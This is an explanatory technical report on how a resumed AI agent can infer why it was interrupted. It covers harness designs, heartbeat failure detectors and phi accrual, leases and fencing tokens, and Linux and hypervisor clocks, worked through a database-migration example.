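# What an AI agent can infer from circumstantial evidence about why it was interrupted

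## How agents are interrupted and what they find when they resume

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a database query. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Agents now work for hours at a time, and the loop often breaks before they finish because a server fails, a cloud provider reclaims a machine, or someone presses a stop button. Interruption here means any break in an agent's execution that the agent did not choose.

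When an agent resumes, it often finds no explanation of why it was interrupted. It may still find circumstantial evidence from which it might infer the reason, such as a gap between two timestamps, a password that no longer works, or a file with a new modification date. How much it can infer depends first on which parts of it survive the interruption.

### What survives when the process ends

The model's weights hold nothing from the task, so all information about it must be supplied to the model as text at each call. The harness is the program that runs the model, executes its tool calls and restarts it. It assembles the text from a saved conversation of earlier messages, tool calls and results. The agent also has a workspace of files and running processes, and credentials that let it act. Outside services, such as databases and code hosts, keep running whether or not the agent does.

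What survives an interruption depends on where the designers put these parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes two successive designs of a hosted service for the company's Claude models. The first kept conversation, harness and workspace together in one container (an isolated environment on a server), so the whole session was lost if the container failed. In the second, the harness writes each event to a log outside itself. If the harness fails, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. If only the workspace container fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model keeps working. Access tokens for custom tools are kept in a vault, and a proxy uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never handles these tokens and would notice a change to one only when a call fails.

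A resumed session can also differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the interruption. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, restores the conversation, the model and any active goal, but resets the goal's turn count, timer and token-spend baseline. Some settings from the original launch are lost unless the user passes them again, and the agent's permissions can depend on which command the user resumed it with. A tool may therefore be missing only because the user left out an option, and the agent cannot tell from the reset counters whether it had used up a budget.

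Changes an agent has made to the outside world remain when it resumes. OpenClaw runs agents behind a long-lived process named the Gateway, and its documentation, *Restart recovery*, warns that a request whose connection broke may already have taken effect. The system keeps conversations in a database, but terminal sessions end with the old process. It instructs the resumed agent to inspect files and external actions before repeating anything.

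### Six causes

Six words cover the causes of an interruption.

| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A fault in software, hardware or network, which nobody intended, ends the run | A bug brings down the harness |
| Limit | A budget, quota, memory cap or time limit runs out | The agent spends its last token |
| Maintenance | Planned work on the machine, or another job that reclaims it, ends the run without being aimed at the agent | An administrator installs an update overnight |
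| Pause | Someone interrupts deliberately and means the same agent to continue | A manager wants to check a step first |
| Stop | Someone interrupts deliberately and does not mean the task to continue | The owner cancels the project |
| Handoff | Someone interrupts deliberately and passes the task to a person or another agent | An engineer takes over by hand |

Products define these categories differently. Several count an out-of-memory kill as a crash, whereas this report counts it as a limit if a memory cap caused it. A pause, a stop and a handoff may look identical on the machine, because they differ in what somebody wants to happen next.

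It can be hard for an agent to recognise that it has hit a limit. *abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026), a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave all threads of a job, including sub-agents, one shared token budget. When the budget runs out, each thread aborts the next time it reports its usage, and may finish its current response first. A thread that has used few tokens can therefore hit the limit because a sub-agent used many.

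Causes can also coincide. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six ways for a control system to intervene in an agent's work: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Escalating to a human is similar to a handoff. Narrowing removes some of the agent's capabilities but does not necessarily end its execution, so an agent might lose a permission at ten o'clock and crash at eleven for an unrelated reason.

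### Why the reason is often missing

A reason record is an explicit statement of why execution ended, written by whatever ended it or observed the end. Some systems produce good records, which leave a resuming agent little to infer. In Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, for example, a tool that is about to run a risky shell command can pause the turn and attach a reason, such as that the command can modify files. The turn then ends with the status "interrupted", and the software checks any request to resume against the session's history to guard against forged approvals.

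A process that ends abruptly has no time to write such a record. *Crash recovery with checkpoint="tool-batch"*, from the agent framework Agno, demonstrates this with a short program. The program starts an agent in a separate process, waits until the first batch of tool results has reached the database, and then kills the process with SIGKILL, a Unix signal that no program can catch or delay. Afterwards, the database still lists the run as RUNNING. An orderly cancellation would have changed the status to CANCELLED, and Agno does not allow a cancelled run to be continued. With the default settings, the database would hold nothing about the killed run, because Agno would save a run only when it completes, pauses, fails or is cancelled.

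Sometimes the reason for an interruption is recorded but the agent does not receive it. After an unexpected exit, OpenClaw searches the operating system's service manager for evidence of how the previous process ended, and leaves the cause as unknown if it finds none. If the main thread hangs for five minutes, a watchdog records the reason in the error log, with the elapsed time and the signal it is about to send, and then kills the process. The interrupted agent gets the same message after a crash as after an orderly restart, "The Gateway restarted while you were working", followed by advice to check the state of things and carry on. The details are in logs and status reports meant for the operator, which the agent could presumably read if it had access to that machine and thought to look. A deliberate suspension leaves even less evidence, because OpenClaw writes no restart marker for it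 and work continues afterwards.

Codex once had a similar gap. When a user interrupted a turn, it notified the user's interface but added nothing to the conversation that the model reads. Graika, jif-oai and Traut point out in *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* that the model could not tell that its earlier work had been aborted and might repeat it, even opening the same pull request twice. Their change adds a hidden message saying that the user interrupted the turn, that commands may have partly run, and that the model should not continue unless the user asks.

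Other harnesses handle different causes of interruption the same way by design, because the same repair works for all of them. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* sends an agent through one procedure whether the platform evicted it from memory, a developer deployed new code or the model's output stalled. The developer's recovery function receives the partial text, the attempt number and the start time of the turn, among other things, but no field for the cause of the interruption. When a crash occurs mid-answer, Trigger.dev's *recovery boot* ordinarily discards the partial answer and resubmits the user's message as a new turn, which may leave the model with no sign of the first attempt.

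Statements that only look like reason records are the worst evidence for an agent trying to work out what happened. Many model providers reject a conversation in which a tool call has no result, so harnesses insert one. LangChain's *createPatchToolCallsMiddleware* inserts a "synthetic cancellation" message for every such call. By default, CloudWeGo's *PatchToolCalls* inserts a message that the call was canceled because "another message came in before it could be completed". That is true if the user did send another message, but CloudWeGo lists two other situations that leave a call without a result, and the default text is the same for both. In one, the user cancels the tool, and in the other, results are lost when the session is restored. Cloudflare instead turns the unfinished call into an error, so an agent could see the same event reported as a cancellation under one harness and a failure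 under another. Neither text is a reason record as defined above, because the program that wrote it had observed only a missing result.

### What a cue is worth

Without a reason record, the agent has only cues, which are observations that bear on the cause of an interruption without stating it. A cue supports one cause over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second. Some harnesses collect cues on purpose. For example, DataRobot's *session management* gives a resuming agent the session's timestamps and a list of the tracked files that changed while it was offline. The agent must still judge what these are evidence of.

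Clear evidence of a fault may not help identify its cause. In Anthropic's first, single-container design, engineers watched sessions through an event stream. They could tell from a stuck session that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or an offline container, because all three looked alike in the stream.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a cue is under one cause than under another. For example, Agno's killed process left behind the status RUNNING. If 90 of every 100 crashes left that status but only 3 of every 100 pauses did (the figures are invented), the likelihood ratio for a crash over a pause would be 30. Pauses would leave it less often because a pause normally gives the harness time to write a more informative status. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue does not help distinguish the two causes.

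How likely a crash is compared with a pause depends on both the ratio and the base rate, which is how often each cause occurs regardless of the cues in this case. If the ratio is 30 in favor of a crash, but the operator pauses this agent thirty times for every time it crashes, the two causes are equally likely.

The ratio also depends on which two causes are being compared, and can change completely with a different pair. A RUNNING status helps distinguish a crash from an orderly pause, but hardly helps distinguish a crash from a stop in which the operator used SIGKILL. In Agno's own demonstration, a script killed the worker on purpose, and the database looked just as it would after a power cut.

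An agent can infer something from the fact that it resumed, but how much depends on the harness. In Agno, a cancelled run never continues, so an agent whose old run continues has good evidence that nobody cancelled it in the orderly way. OpenClaw lets a supervising program do something similar by labelling each period of work with a token. After a deliberate stop, the supervisor starts the next Gateway under a different token so that the stopped work does not run again. If the operator does not set a token, work resumes automatically after every orderly shutdown, whatever the operator intended, so resuming is weak evidence about anyone's wishes.

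These ratios hold only if nobody has tampered with the cue. Spoofing means producing, altering or removing a cue so that it points to a false cause. A cue that is easy to spoof is much less useful when someone has a motive to mislead the agent.

### Three questions that a cue may answer

"Why was I interrupted?" combines three questions that require different evidence. The first is what physically happened, such as whether the process ran out of memory, lost its network connection, or received a signal. The second is whether somebody intended the interruption. The third is whether the agent may continue now.

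How an agent was interrupted, whether someone intended it, and whether the agent may resume are separate questions, and answering one rarely answers the others. An agent that finds a record of its process receiving SIGKILL knows how it was stopped, but not whether the signal came from an administrator or from the operating system reclaiming memory. Even if the agent knows that someone interrupted it deliberately, it may not know whether it is allowed to resume, because that person could have meant to pause it or to stop it for good.

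A system can sometimes determine whether an agent has permission to continue without knowing why it was interrupted. When OpenClaw resumes a turn after an orderly restart, whatever the reason for it, it checks that the person who originally asked for the work still has access. If they don't, the recovery fails rather than using another participant's authority. This check covers authority, which is only part of permission. When a user interrupts Codex mid-turn, its credentials normally all keep working, but the model still receives an inserted message with an instruction not to continue.

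### The database migration

For example, an agent might be migrating a database and keeping a numbered log of its work. Entry 412 is timestamped 22:14. The agent resumes six hours later, at 04:14, with its conversation intact. The database now rejects its write token but accepts its read token, and a configuration file in the workspace changed at 22:20. There is no record of why the agent was interrupted.

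Several explanations fit these facts, which is much of the difficulty. An operator may have seen something alarming at 22:20, withdrawn write access and edited the configuration to halt the migration. Alternatively, the process may have crashed at 22:15, a scheduled job may have rewritten the file five minutes later, and the write token may have expired during the night. The database might be under maintenance and accepting only reads. A second agent may also have taken over the migration and now hold the only valid write token.

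If the clock and the log are accurate, entry 412 shows that the agent was still running at 22:14, but not when the run ended. The agent could have kept working past 22:20 and changed the file itself, and its process could then have ended before it wrote entry 413. The refused token suggests that someone intended to stop the agent from writing, but an expiry date set weeks earlier would have the same effect. The refusal establishes that this token cannot write to this database at 04:14, but not whether the agent is permitted to request a new one.

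## Missing heartbeats: what theory says about silence

A heartbeat is a short message that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. When an agent's process ends, its heartbeats stop, and the program that monitors them may have recorded when the last one arrived. If the agent can read that record when it resumes, it can see that the silence began around the time it was interrupted. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved limits on what an observer can conclude from such a silence.

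### Heartbeats and timeouts

The monitored process sends a heartbeat every few seconds, and the monitor restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer reaches a preset limit, called the timeout, the monitor adds the process to a list of suspects. Hazelcast, a system that spreads data over several servers, uses this method by default. An example in Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration* sets a heartbeat every 5 seconds and a timeout of 120 seconds, so a server can miss more than twenty heartbeats in a row before the monitor suspects it. A shorter timeout would detect real failures sooner but would also make the monitor suspect more servers that were only slow.

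An expired timeout establishes only that no heartbeat arrived. Katz and Ward (2010), in *Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD)*, specified a heartbeat protocol for pairs of networked systems such as routers. According to a passage reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a system that receives nothing from its neighbour for the agreed time marks the session as down and records diagnostic code 1. This code means that the detection time expired and does not identify the cause. Under a draft revision of the standard, the IETF's *Bidirectional Forwarding Detection* (2026), the system is to assume that some component in the path to the neighbour has failed, which could be the neighbour itself, a cable or a switch in between.

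### Why a dead process looks like a slow one

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) establishes the best-known limit. A group of processes must all agree on one value, 0 or 1. Every message arrives intact and exactly once, and no process sends false ones. But a message may take any length of time to arrive, a process may run at any speed, and the processes have no synchronized clocks, which rules out timeouts. Under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee that the group reaches a decision if even one process may die unannounced.

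The proof uses undecided states, in which both values are still possible. Fischer and colleagues first show that every protocol has an undecided starting state. To reach a decision, the group must at some point take a single step that settles the value. Suppose one process, P, takes this step, and the outcome depends on which of two messages P handles first. The other processes must be able to decide without P, because P may be dead. But if P is only slow, it can still handle the two messages in either order after the others have decided, and so lead the group to either value. This contradicts the decision the others have already made, so some order of delivery always keeps the group undecided, and the delays can continue forever.

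Anyone watching a silent agent faces the same difficulty. The agent may have died just after its last heartbeat, or it may be running slowly or have a heartbeat still on the way. If there is no limit on delay, both explanations fit the silence equally well, however long it lasts. The word "unannounced" also matters, because a process that announced its end would have left a reason record.

Fischer and colleagues add that such problems may still be solvable in practice, but that a solution needs realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker guarantee, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

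### What timing assumptions buy

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how good a detector has to be to get around the impossibility. In their model, each process has a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. It can make mistakes and later correct them. Two properties describe its quality:

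- Completeness means that every process that crashes eventually comes under permanent suspicion.
- Accuracy limits wrong suspicions. In its strongest form, no process comes under suspicion before it crashes.

Completeness alone is useless, because a detector that permanently suspects every process has it. Combining it with accuracy is hard, and how far that is possible depends on the assumptions about timing. If every message takes a fixed and known time and all processes run at the same rate with synchronized clocks, a timeout gives a perfect detector.

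A weaker assumption is that limits on delay and speed exist but are unknown, and hold only after some unknown moment. Chandra and Toueg give a method for this case. Whenever a heartbeat arrives from a suspected process, the monitor stops suspecting that process and lengthens its timeout. After finitely many mistakes, the timeout exceeds the true limit, and the monitor never wrongly suspects that process again. However, the monitor cannot tell when it has reached this point, so it can never confirm that a particular suspicion is correct. If no limits exist, premature timeouts may continue forever.

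A crashed process never recovers in this model. An agent that falls silent for six hours and then resumes under the same identity would therefore count as a very slow process, and a monitor that had listed it as crashed would have been wrong. Other programs may have acted on that mistake in the meantime.

Some systems respond to a wrong suspicion by in effect forcing the suspected process to crash. Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs that Chandra and Toueg discuss, does this by removing the process from all the groups it belongs to. Other programs then cannot distinguish it from a process that crashed by itself. Fauconnier and Guerraoui observe that most reliable distributed systems rely on a membership service that likewise aims to look like a perfect failure detector.

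Missing heartbeats can therefore be the cause of an agent's interruption as well as its effect. A supervising program may have killed a healthy agent because a congested network delayed its heartbeats. OpenClaw's watchdog works similarly from inside the machine, killing a process whose main thread has hung for five minutes. The order of events can help distinguish cause from effect. If the monitor received the agent's last heartbeat at 22:10 but the agent was still writing log entries at 22:14, the heartbeats stopped arriving before the agent was interrupted.

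### Phi: putting a number on suspicion

A timeout gives a yes or a no. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a detector that instead outputs a level of suspicion, phi, which rises as the silence grows:

φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and P(t) is the probability that a heartbeat arrives more than t after the previous one. To estimate P(t), the detector stores the latest arrival times, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between them, and assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution.

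Suppose an agent's heartbeats arrive on average every 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the monitor has received none for 45 seconds. That is three standard deviations above the mean, which a normal distribution exceeds with probability 0.00135, so phi is about 2.9. Phi was about 1.6 at 40 seconds and will be about 9 if the silence reaches 60 seconds.

Phi adapts to the network. If the standard deviation were 15 seconds instead of 5, the same 45-second silence would give a phi of only 0.8. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* explains that when the network becomes slow or unreliable, the detector needs a longer silence before it suspects a server.

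Hayashibara and colleagues explain phi as an error rate. If a monitor suspects a process as soon as phi reaches 1, a late heartbeat will prove it wrong about 10% of the time. The rate falls to about 1% at 2 and about 0.1% at 3. In the example, 0.00135 is the probability of so long a silence if the agent is alive, not the probability that the agent is alive given the silence. A dead agent is certain to be silent, so the likelihood ratio in favour of death is 1 divided by 0.00135, or about 740. If the agent dies in only one of every 10,000 intervals (an invented base rate), the odds after 45 seconds are still more than 13 to 1 that it is alive.

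As the silence continues, the likelihood ratio favoring the hypothesis that the heartbeats have stopped soon outweighs any reasonable base rate. But the length of the silence doesn't help distinguish an agent that an administrator killed from one that a bug brought down. Both are certain to be silent, so the likelihood ratio between those two causes is 1 both at 45 seconds and after six hours.

Even the detector's confidence that a heartbeat is missing, not just late, depends on assuming that the intervals between heartbeats follow a normal distribution, which they don't closely do on real networks. Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector for a week on an ordinary internet connection. A machine in Switzerland sent a heartbeat to one in Japan about every 100 milliseconds, and about 0.4% of the 5,845,712 heartbeats never arrived. Neither machine failed, but the losses came in bursts,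 the longest of which was 1,093 heartbeats in a row, or about two minutes of silence. With the whole week's mean and standard deviation, the formula gives such a silence a phi of roughly 250,000, which means it should practically never happen, even over the lifetime of the universe.

A very high phi is therefore best read as "much longer than usual". Software such as Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed applications, still uses the method. Its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* sends a heartbeat every second by default, and each application sets the level of suspicion that calls for action.

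### The agent's own heartbeats

Any of the six causes of interruption can make an agent's heartbeats go missing, so their absence is better evidence of when the interruption happened than of why. If the harness sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and the monitor received the last one at 22:31, the heartbeats probably stopped within about 30 seconds of then, provided the monitor's clock was right and the network lost no heartbeats.

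The time of a heartbeat can still rule out explanations. In the database migration, one explanation was that the process crashed at 22:15 and a scheduled job changed the configuration file at 22:20. A heartbeat from that process at 22:31 would rule out the crash and make it more plausible that the agent changed the file itself.

A heartbeat's contents can reveal more about a silence than the silence alone. In Hayashibara and colleagues' detector, each heartbeat carries a sequence number. Suppose the last number before a silence was 4,000 and the process keeps its counter in memory. If the first number afterwards is 4,720, the process was sending all along and the network lost 719 heartbeats. If it is 4,001, the process probably froze and then continued. A counter that restarts from zero suggests a new process. Each pattern suggests what physically happened, but an operator could have caused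 any of them on purpose.

A harness may keep sending heartbeats while the agent does nothing, for example when it is waiting for a person to approve a command or has run out of tokens. An agent that finds an unbroken series of heartbeats across the gap can therefore largely rule out a power cut or a killed harness.

### Comparing heartbeats with those of other processes

The heartbeats of other processes are usually better evidence of the cause. Suppose that ten agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in any given minute, independently of one another. The chance that all ten crash in the same given minute is 1 in 10⁴⁰. If all ten fall silent together, a shared cause is far more likely than ten separate crashes, even if shared causes are rare.

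| Which heartbeats stopped | What this favours | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| All processes everywhere | A fault in the monitor, or in a network or service that all of them use | An operator shutting down the whole system |
| All processes on one host | A fault in the host, or maintenance on it | An operator shutting down that host |
| All agents on one job, across several hosts | A shared budget running out, or someone cancelling the job | A bug that the same input triggers in each agent |
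| This agent only | A local fault, a limit of its own, or an act aimed at it | A fault in the connection between this agent and the monitor |

The table separates shared causes from local ones, but either kind can be an accident or a decision. Someone can stop a hundred agents with one command, and a bug can stop just one. An agent that learns it was the only one to go silent has somewhat more reason to think somebody singled it out, but how much more depends on how often agents of its kind crash alone.

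The comparison works best when the agent knows what the processes share. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such a case at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's customers use virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on shared hosts and reach their disks over a network. If a storage or network fault cuts a virtual machine off from its disk, the machine crashes, and the computing cluster's failure detector may wrongly attribute the crash to the computing software in the virtual machine. Teams responsible for different parts of the system blamed each other. To settle such cases, engineers collected disk failures from many virtual machines and mapped them onto the network's layout, which let them trace many of the failures to overloaded storage or to unplanned reboots of the switch that connects a rack of servers.

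Having more than one monitor also helps, because two of Chandra and Toueg's failure detectors may disagree about the same process, and their disagreement is evidence. If one monitor received heartbeats throughout and another received none, the agent was running and the fault lay between it and the second monitor. With a single monitor, the agent should consider whether the monitoring itself failed. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026) describes this happening in routers with a main and a standby control processor. When the main one fails and the standby takes over, heartbeats can stop long enough for remote systems to declare a failure.

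### Gray failure: heartbeats without work

Huang and colleagues argue that most cloud incidents involve a state between running and not running, which they call gray failure. They define a system as being in gray failure when its own monitoring shows that it is healthy but at least one application using it detects that it is unhealthy.

A heartbeat can easily miss this kind of failure. If one module of a server handles requests and another sends heartbeats, the first can get stuck while the second keeps running. In *Gray Failure*, Huang and Li (2024) show a single process with 233 live threads (parts of a program that run side by side). A heartbeat from one thread is weak evidence about the other 232. An agent's harness could fail in the same way, with a background thread sending heartbeats for hours while a tool call hangs.

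The route a heartbeat takes also matters. In another case at Azure, virtual machines lost their network connections, for instance because of a faulty driver. The monitor did not detect the failure, because a program on the host collected the heartbeats locally and forwarded them over its own working connection. Nobody began a repair until a customer complained.

According to Huang and colleagues, these failures often develop in stages. Small faults stay hidden at first, then applications begin to have problems, and finally the system goes down and the monitor detects it. A typical example is a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up memory that it never releases. If an agent's run ended this way, the last heartbeat shows only when the final stage happened. The evidence about the cause lies earlier in the run, perhaps in tool calls that were getting slower.

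A restart can hide the problem that caused a crash. One Azure storage server was running out of capacity, but because of a reporting bug the storage manager kept sending it data until it crashed. The reboot made the server look healthy, so the manager sent more data and it crashed again. An agent that has been interrupted several times at the same step should suspect that the cause is still there, even if heartbeats have looked normal since the last restart.

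Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health instead of a single heartbeat. An agent could do a simple version of this by including the number of its latest completed log entry in each heartbeat, which would let a monitor tell a working agent from one that is merely switched on.

### Frozen processes, leases and fencing tokens

A process can also freeze and later continue from the same instruction, with its memory intact. It does not load a checkpoint or receive a restart message, so unless it checks a clock, it has no sign that time has passed. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) lists several causes. The program may pause to free unused memory, which has been known to take minutes. It may be waiting for a slow disk or competing with other programs for the processor. Someone may also have sent it SIGSTOP, a Unix signal that freezes a process until another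 signal releases it. Kleppmann mentions SIGSTOP being sent by accident, but an operator could also send it deliberately, and the process could not detect the difference.

A frozen process is dangerous if it held a lock, the exclusive right to do some piece of work. Designers usually make such a lock expire after a set time, since otherwise a crashed process would hold it forever. A lock that expires is called a lease. Suppose one process takes a lease on a file and freezes, the lease runs out, and a second process takes it over. When the first process resumes, it writes to the file as though it still held the lease, and may destroy the second process's work.

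Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because the process can freeze between the check and the write. The write may also arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

His remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a process takes the lease. The first process gets 33 and the second gets 34, and both must send their number with every write. Once the storage system has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any with 33. This protects the data even if no one knows why the first process stopped responding.

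Kleppmann wrote his article to criticize Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), replied the next day. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, they disagreed about whether Redlock's timing checks are good enough in practice, but both accepted that fencing tokens give a stronger guarantee where the storage supports them.

A rejected fencing token shows a resuming agent that another process has since taken over the lease and written something, but not how the agent lost the lease. etcd, a database that many systems use for coordination, comes with a demonstration in which the user halts one client, revokes its lease by hand and lets a second client write. When the first client resumes, the storage refuses its write with a message that its version differs from the existing one. The storage only compares versions, so the error would be the same if the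 lease had simply expired.

### How easily heartbeats can be forged

Fischer and colleagues exclude malicious processes, and Chandra and Toueg assume that processes fail only by crashing, so neither theoretical paper considers attackers. On a real network, anyone who can send messages to the monitor can forge unauthenticated heartbeats. A forger could make a dead agent look alive for an extra hour, causing the agent to later misdate its interruption and connect it with the wrong events.

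Signing each heartbeat with a secret key makes this harder, but an attacker could still record genuine heartbeats and resend them. An IETF review of BFD's security devotes a section to such replays. A sequence number or timestamp inside the signed message lets the monitor reject old copies.

Signing heartbeats does not prevent them from being deleted. An attacker who controls part of the path can discard every heartbeat, and the monitor's record will look just as if the agent had died. A badly configured firewall can do the same by accident. An authenticated, recent heartbeat is therefore fairly good evidence that something holding the agent's key was running. A missing heartbeat is easy to fake, so it deserves less weight when somebody has a motive to mislead.

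### What silence cannot support

Suppose the agent in the database migration gets the monitor's full record. The agent's last heartbeat arrived at 22:31, three other agents on the same host never missed one, and the agent's counter has restarted from zero. If nobody tampered with the record, the host probably stayed up, and the agent's process ended rather than froze. A bug, a memory cap and an operator's kill command all remain possible causes. If an operator did kill the process, the record doesn't show whether that person wanted the migration to continue.

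The agent has also received no instruction to stop, but it should not take that as permission. Someone who had just killed the process might see no need to message it, and a message sent during the gap might have had no process to receive it.

The agent also cannot assume that its task was left untouched during the interruption. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a master program that responds to rising suspicion in steps. At a low level of phi it sends a worker no new jobs, at a moderate level it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high level it removes the worker from its list. Under such a scheme, another agent could have taken over the migration within minutes of 22:31, even if the interruption was only a network fault.

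## Elapsed time: clocks, snapshots and tests of language models

Many agents will never see a monitor's record of their heartbeats, but almost any agent that can run a command can read a clock. The model cannot sense how long an interruption lasted, so the agent has to compare a clock reading from after the interruption with a timestamp from before it. A computer keeps several clocks that react differently to a frozen process, a sleeping machine and a reboot, so comparing them can show what physically happened.

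### Clocks and identifiers on a Linux machine

Linux runs on most servers, and the Linux man-pages' *clock_getres(2)* describes three clocks that matter here:

- The wall clock gives the date and time of day. A user with the right privileges can set it, and synchronization software corrects it, so it can jump in either direction.
- The monotonic clock counts the seconds since the machine booted, leaving out any time the machine spent suspended (asleep with its memory preserved). Nobody can set it, and it never runs backwards.
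- The boot-time clock works like the monotonic clock but includes time spent suspended.

The difference between the monotonic and boot-time clocks is the total time the machine has spent suspended since it booted. In the manual's sample output, the monotonic clock reads about 14 hours 33 minutes and the boot-time clock about 20 hours 11 minutes, so that machine had been suspended for more than five and a half hours.

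The boot identifier and process start times also help. The boot identifier is a random number that the kernel, the core of the operating system, generates early in the boot process. It is unique for every running kernel, according to systemd's *sd_id128_get_boot(3)*. Linux records each process's start time as the time since boot, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_stat(5)*.

An agent can learn something from these values even if it saved no earlier readings. Suppose that at 04:14 the boot-time clock reads 100 hours. The machine booted more than four days ago, so it did not reboot during the night. If the monotonic clock also reads 100 hours, the machine has not been suspended since it booted. If the harness process started 99 hours and 59 minutes after boot, a new process has been running the agent since 04:13. The agent must look up the harness's start time specifically, because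 each command it runs has its own process and start time.

A monotonic reading of 94 hours would be harder to interpret, because the machine would have slept for six hours at some point in those four days, but not necessarily that night. Only an earlier reading could establish whether it slept that night, so it would help if the harness saved all five values with each log entry. The table gives the readings to expect at 04:14 if the harness last saved them at 22:14.

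| What happened | Wall clock | Monotonic clock | Boot-time clock | Boot identifier | Process start time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process froze while the machine kept running | 6 hours later | 6 hours more | 6 hours more | Same | Same |
| The machine was suspended | 6 hours later | Almost unchanged | 6 hours more | Same | Same |
| The machine rebooted | 6 hours later | Time since the reboot | Time since the reboot | New | New |
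| Only the harness process restarted | 6 hours later | 6 hours more | 6 hours more | Same | New |
| The host restored a snapshot from 22:14 | May still read 22:14 | Depends on the hypervisor | Depends on the hypervisor | Same | Same |

The last row concerns virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor runs them, and the system inside each one is called a guest. A snapshot is a saved copy of a guest. In Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, a snapshot includes the guest's entire memory, so the boot identifier and the process start time should be unchanged when the guest is restored.

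### Where hypervisors differ

A hypervisor can also freeze a guest without restoring anything. Hypervisor documentation usually calls this pausing, and it happens during migrations and snapshots as well as when an operator orders it. The guest's kernel takes no part in the freeze, and according to comments in the source code of crosvm, another hypervisor, the freeze does not inherently count as a suspension for that kernel. The boot-time clock may therefore leave out the frozen time, even though it is meant to include time spent suspended.

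In QEMU, a widely used hypervisor, this came about when Tosatti (2013), in *kvmclock*, made the guest's main time source stop while the guest is frozen. The change was made partly because a long freeze could cause an arithmetic overflow, and partly because users rely on the monotonic clock to count only running time. The guest's wall clock depends on the same source. According to Prisma, a database company, it is the monotonic clock plus an offset that is set at boot or adjusted when a snapshot is restored. After a freeze from 22:14 to 04:14, all three clocks could therefore still read as if it were 22:14, and the agent would have no local sign of a gap.

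Users of the cloud provider Fly.io have run into this problem. In the forum thread *Outdated System Time after Suspension*, one user found that a clock device supplied by the host was accurate even when the guest's own date was wrong. In a second thread, *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, a user reported that cryptographic signatures failed on every request until the guest's clock resynchronized. An agent whose credentials fail just after it resumes should therefore check its clock before concluding that somebody revoked them.

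Other systems behave differently:

- A tester's report on Red Hat Bugzilla (2015) describes guests on IBM's POWER processors whose system time kept running during a freeze, which did not happen on ordinary x86 processors.
- Zhou (2025), in *hw/i386/kvm*, reports that a guest's monotonic clock may jump forward after a live migration, in which a running guest moves to another host.
- Zhang, in *Should QEMU (accel=kvm) kvm-clock/guest_tsc stop counting during downtime blackout?*, offers a change that would make the guest's clock advance by the length of the downtime.
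- According to the notes on crosvm's *UPSTREAM*, a change that added snapshot support for this clock, the clock falls back to zero if the hypervisor does not set it after restoring a guest.

An agent that does not know its hypervisor and version should therefore draw little from a monotonic clock that stood still.

Some hypervisors provide more direct evidence. KVM, the virtualization system built into Linux, has a flag that indicates to a guest that its host paused one of its virtual processors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *KVM-specific MSRs*. *Avoid soft lockup message when KVM is stopped by host* proposed such a flag because the guest's kernel could misidentify a pause as a soft lockup, a fault in which a processor appears stuck. The flag doesn't record why the host paused the processor. In the proposed design, the guest kernel's watchdog clears the flag, so an agent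 that checks later may find it already cleared.

UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a more durable sign for snapshots, a random 128-bit generation number that changes when a host restores a guest from a snapshot or backup, or clones it. The number stays the same when the guest is frozen, rebooted or migrated live. UAPI Group's separate *UAPI.13 VMClock* specification adds a marker that changes whenever something may have disturbed the guest's clock, such as a live migration. If only that marker has changed, a migration is a good explanation, but if the generation number has changed too, the guest was probably restored or cloned.

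Restoring a snapshot returns an agent's memory to an earlier state but leaves the outside world unchanged. If the host saved the guest just after 22:14 and the agent then migrated more tables for an hour, the restored agent would remember nothing later than entry 412, but the database would still contain that hour's work. The agent's last memory would then show when the snapshot was taken, not when the interruption happened.

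### What length and timing add

Once the agent has estimated when the gap began and ended, it can compare those times with events it knows about. A timeout fixes the length of a gap, a quota reset fixes its end, and a maintenance window restricts both ends.

In the database migration, the gap between the last log entry and the resumption is exactly six hours. Suppose the model provider locks an account out for six hours when it exceeds its quota, and the harness exits when the lockout starts and restarts when it ends. Suppose also that 90% of lockouts leave a gap within one minute of six hours, while a crash is equally likely to leave a gap of any length up to twelve hours. That two-minute window is 2 of the 720 possible minutes, so a crash would leave a gap within it about 0.28% of the time. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio in favour of a lockout over a crash is about 320.

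That figure is correct only if the agent stopped at 22:14. If the monitor received the agent's last heartbeat at 22:31, the gap was about 5 hours 43 minutes, which doesn't match the lockout.

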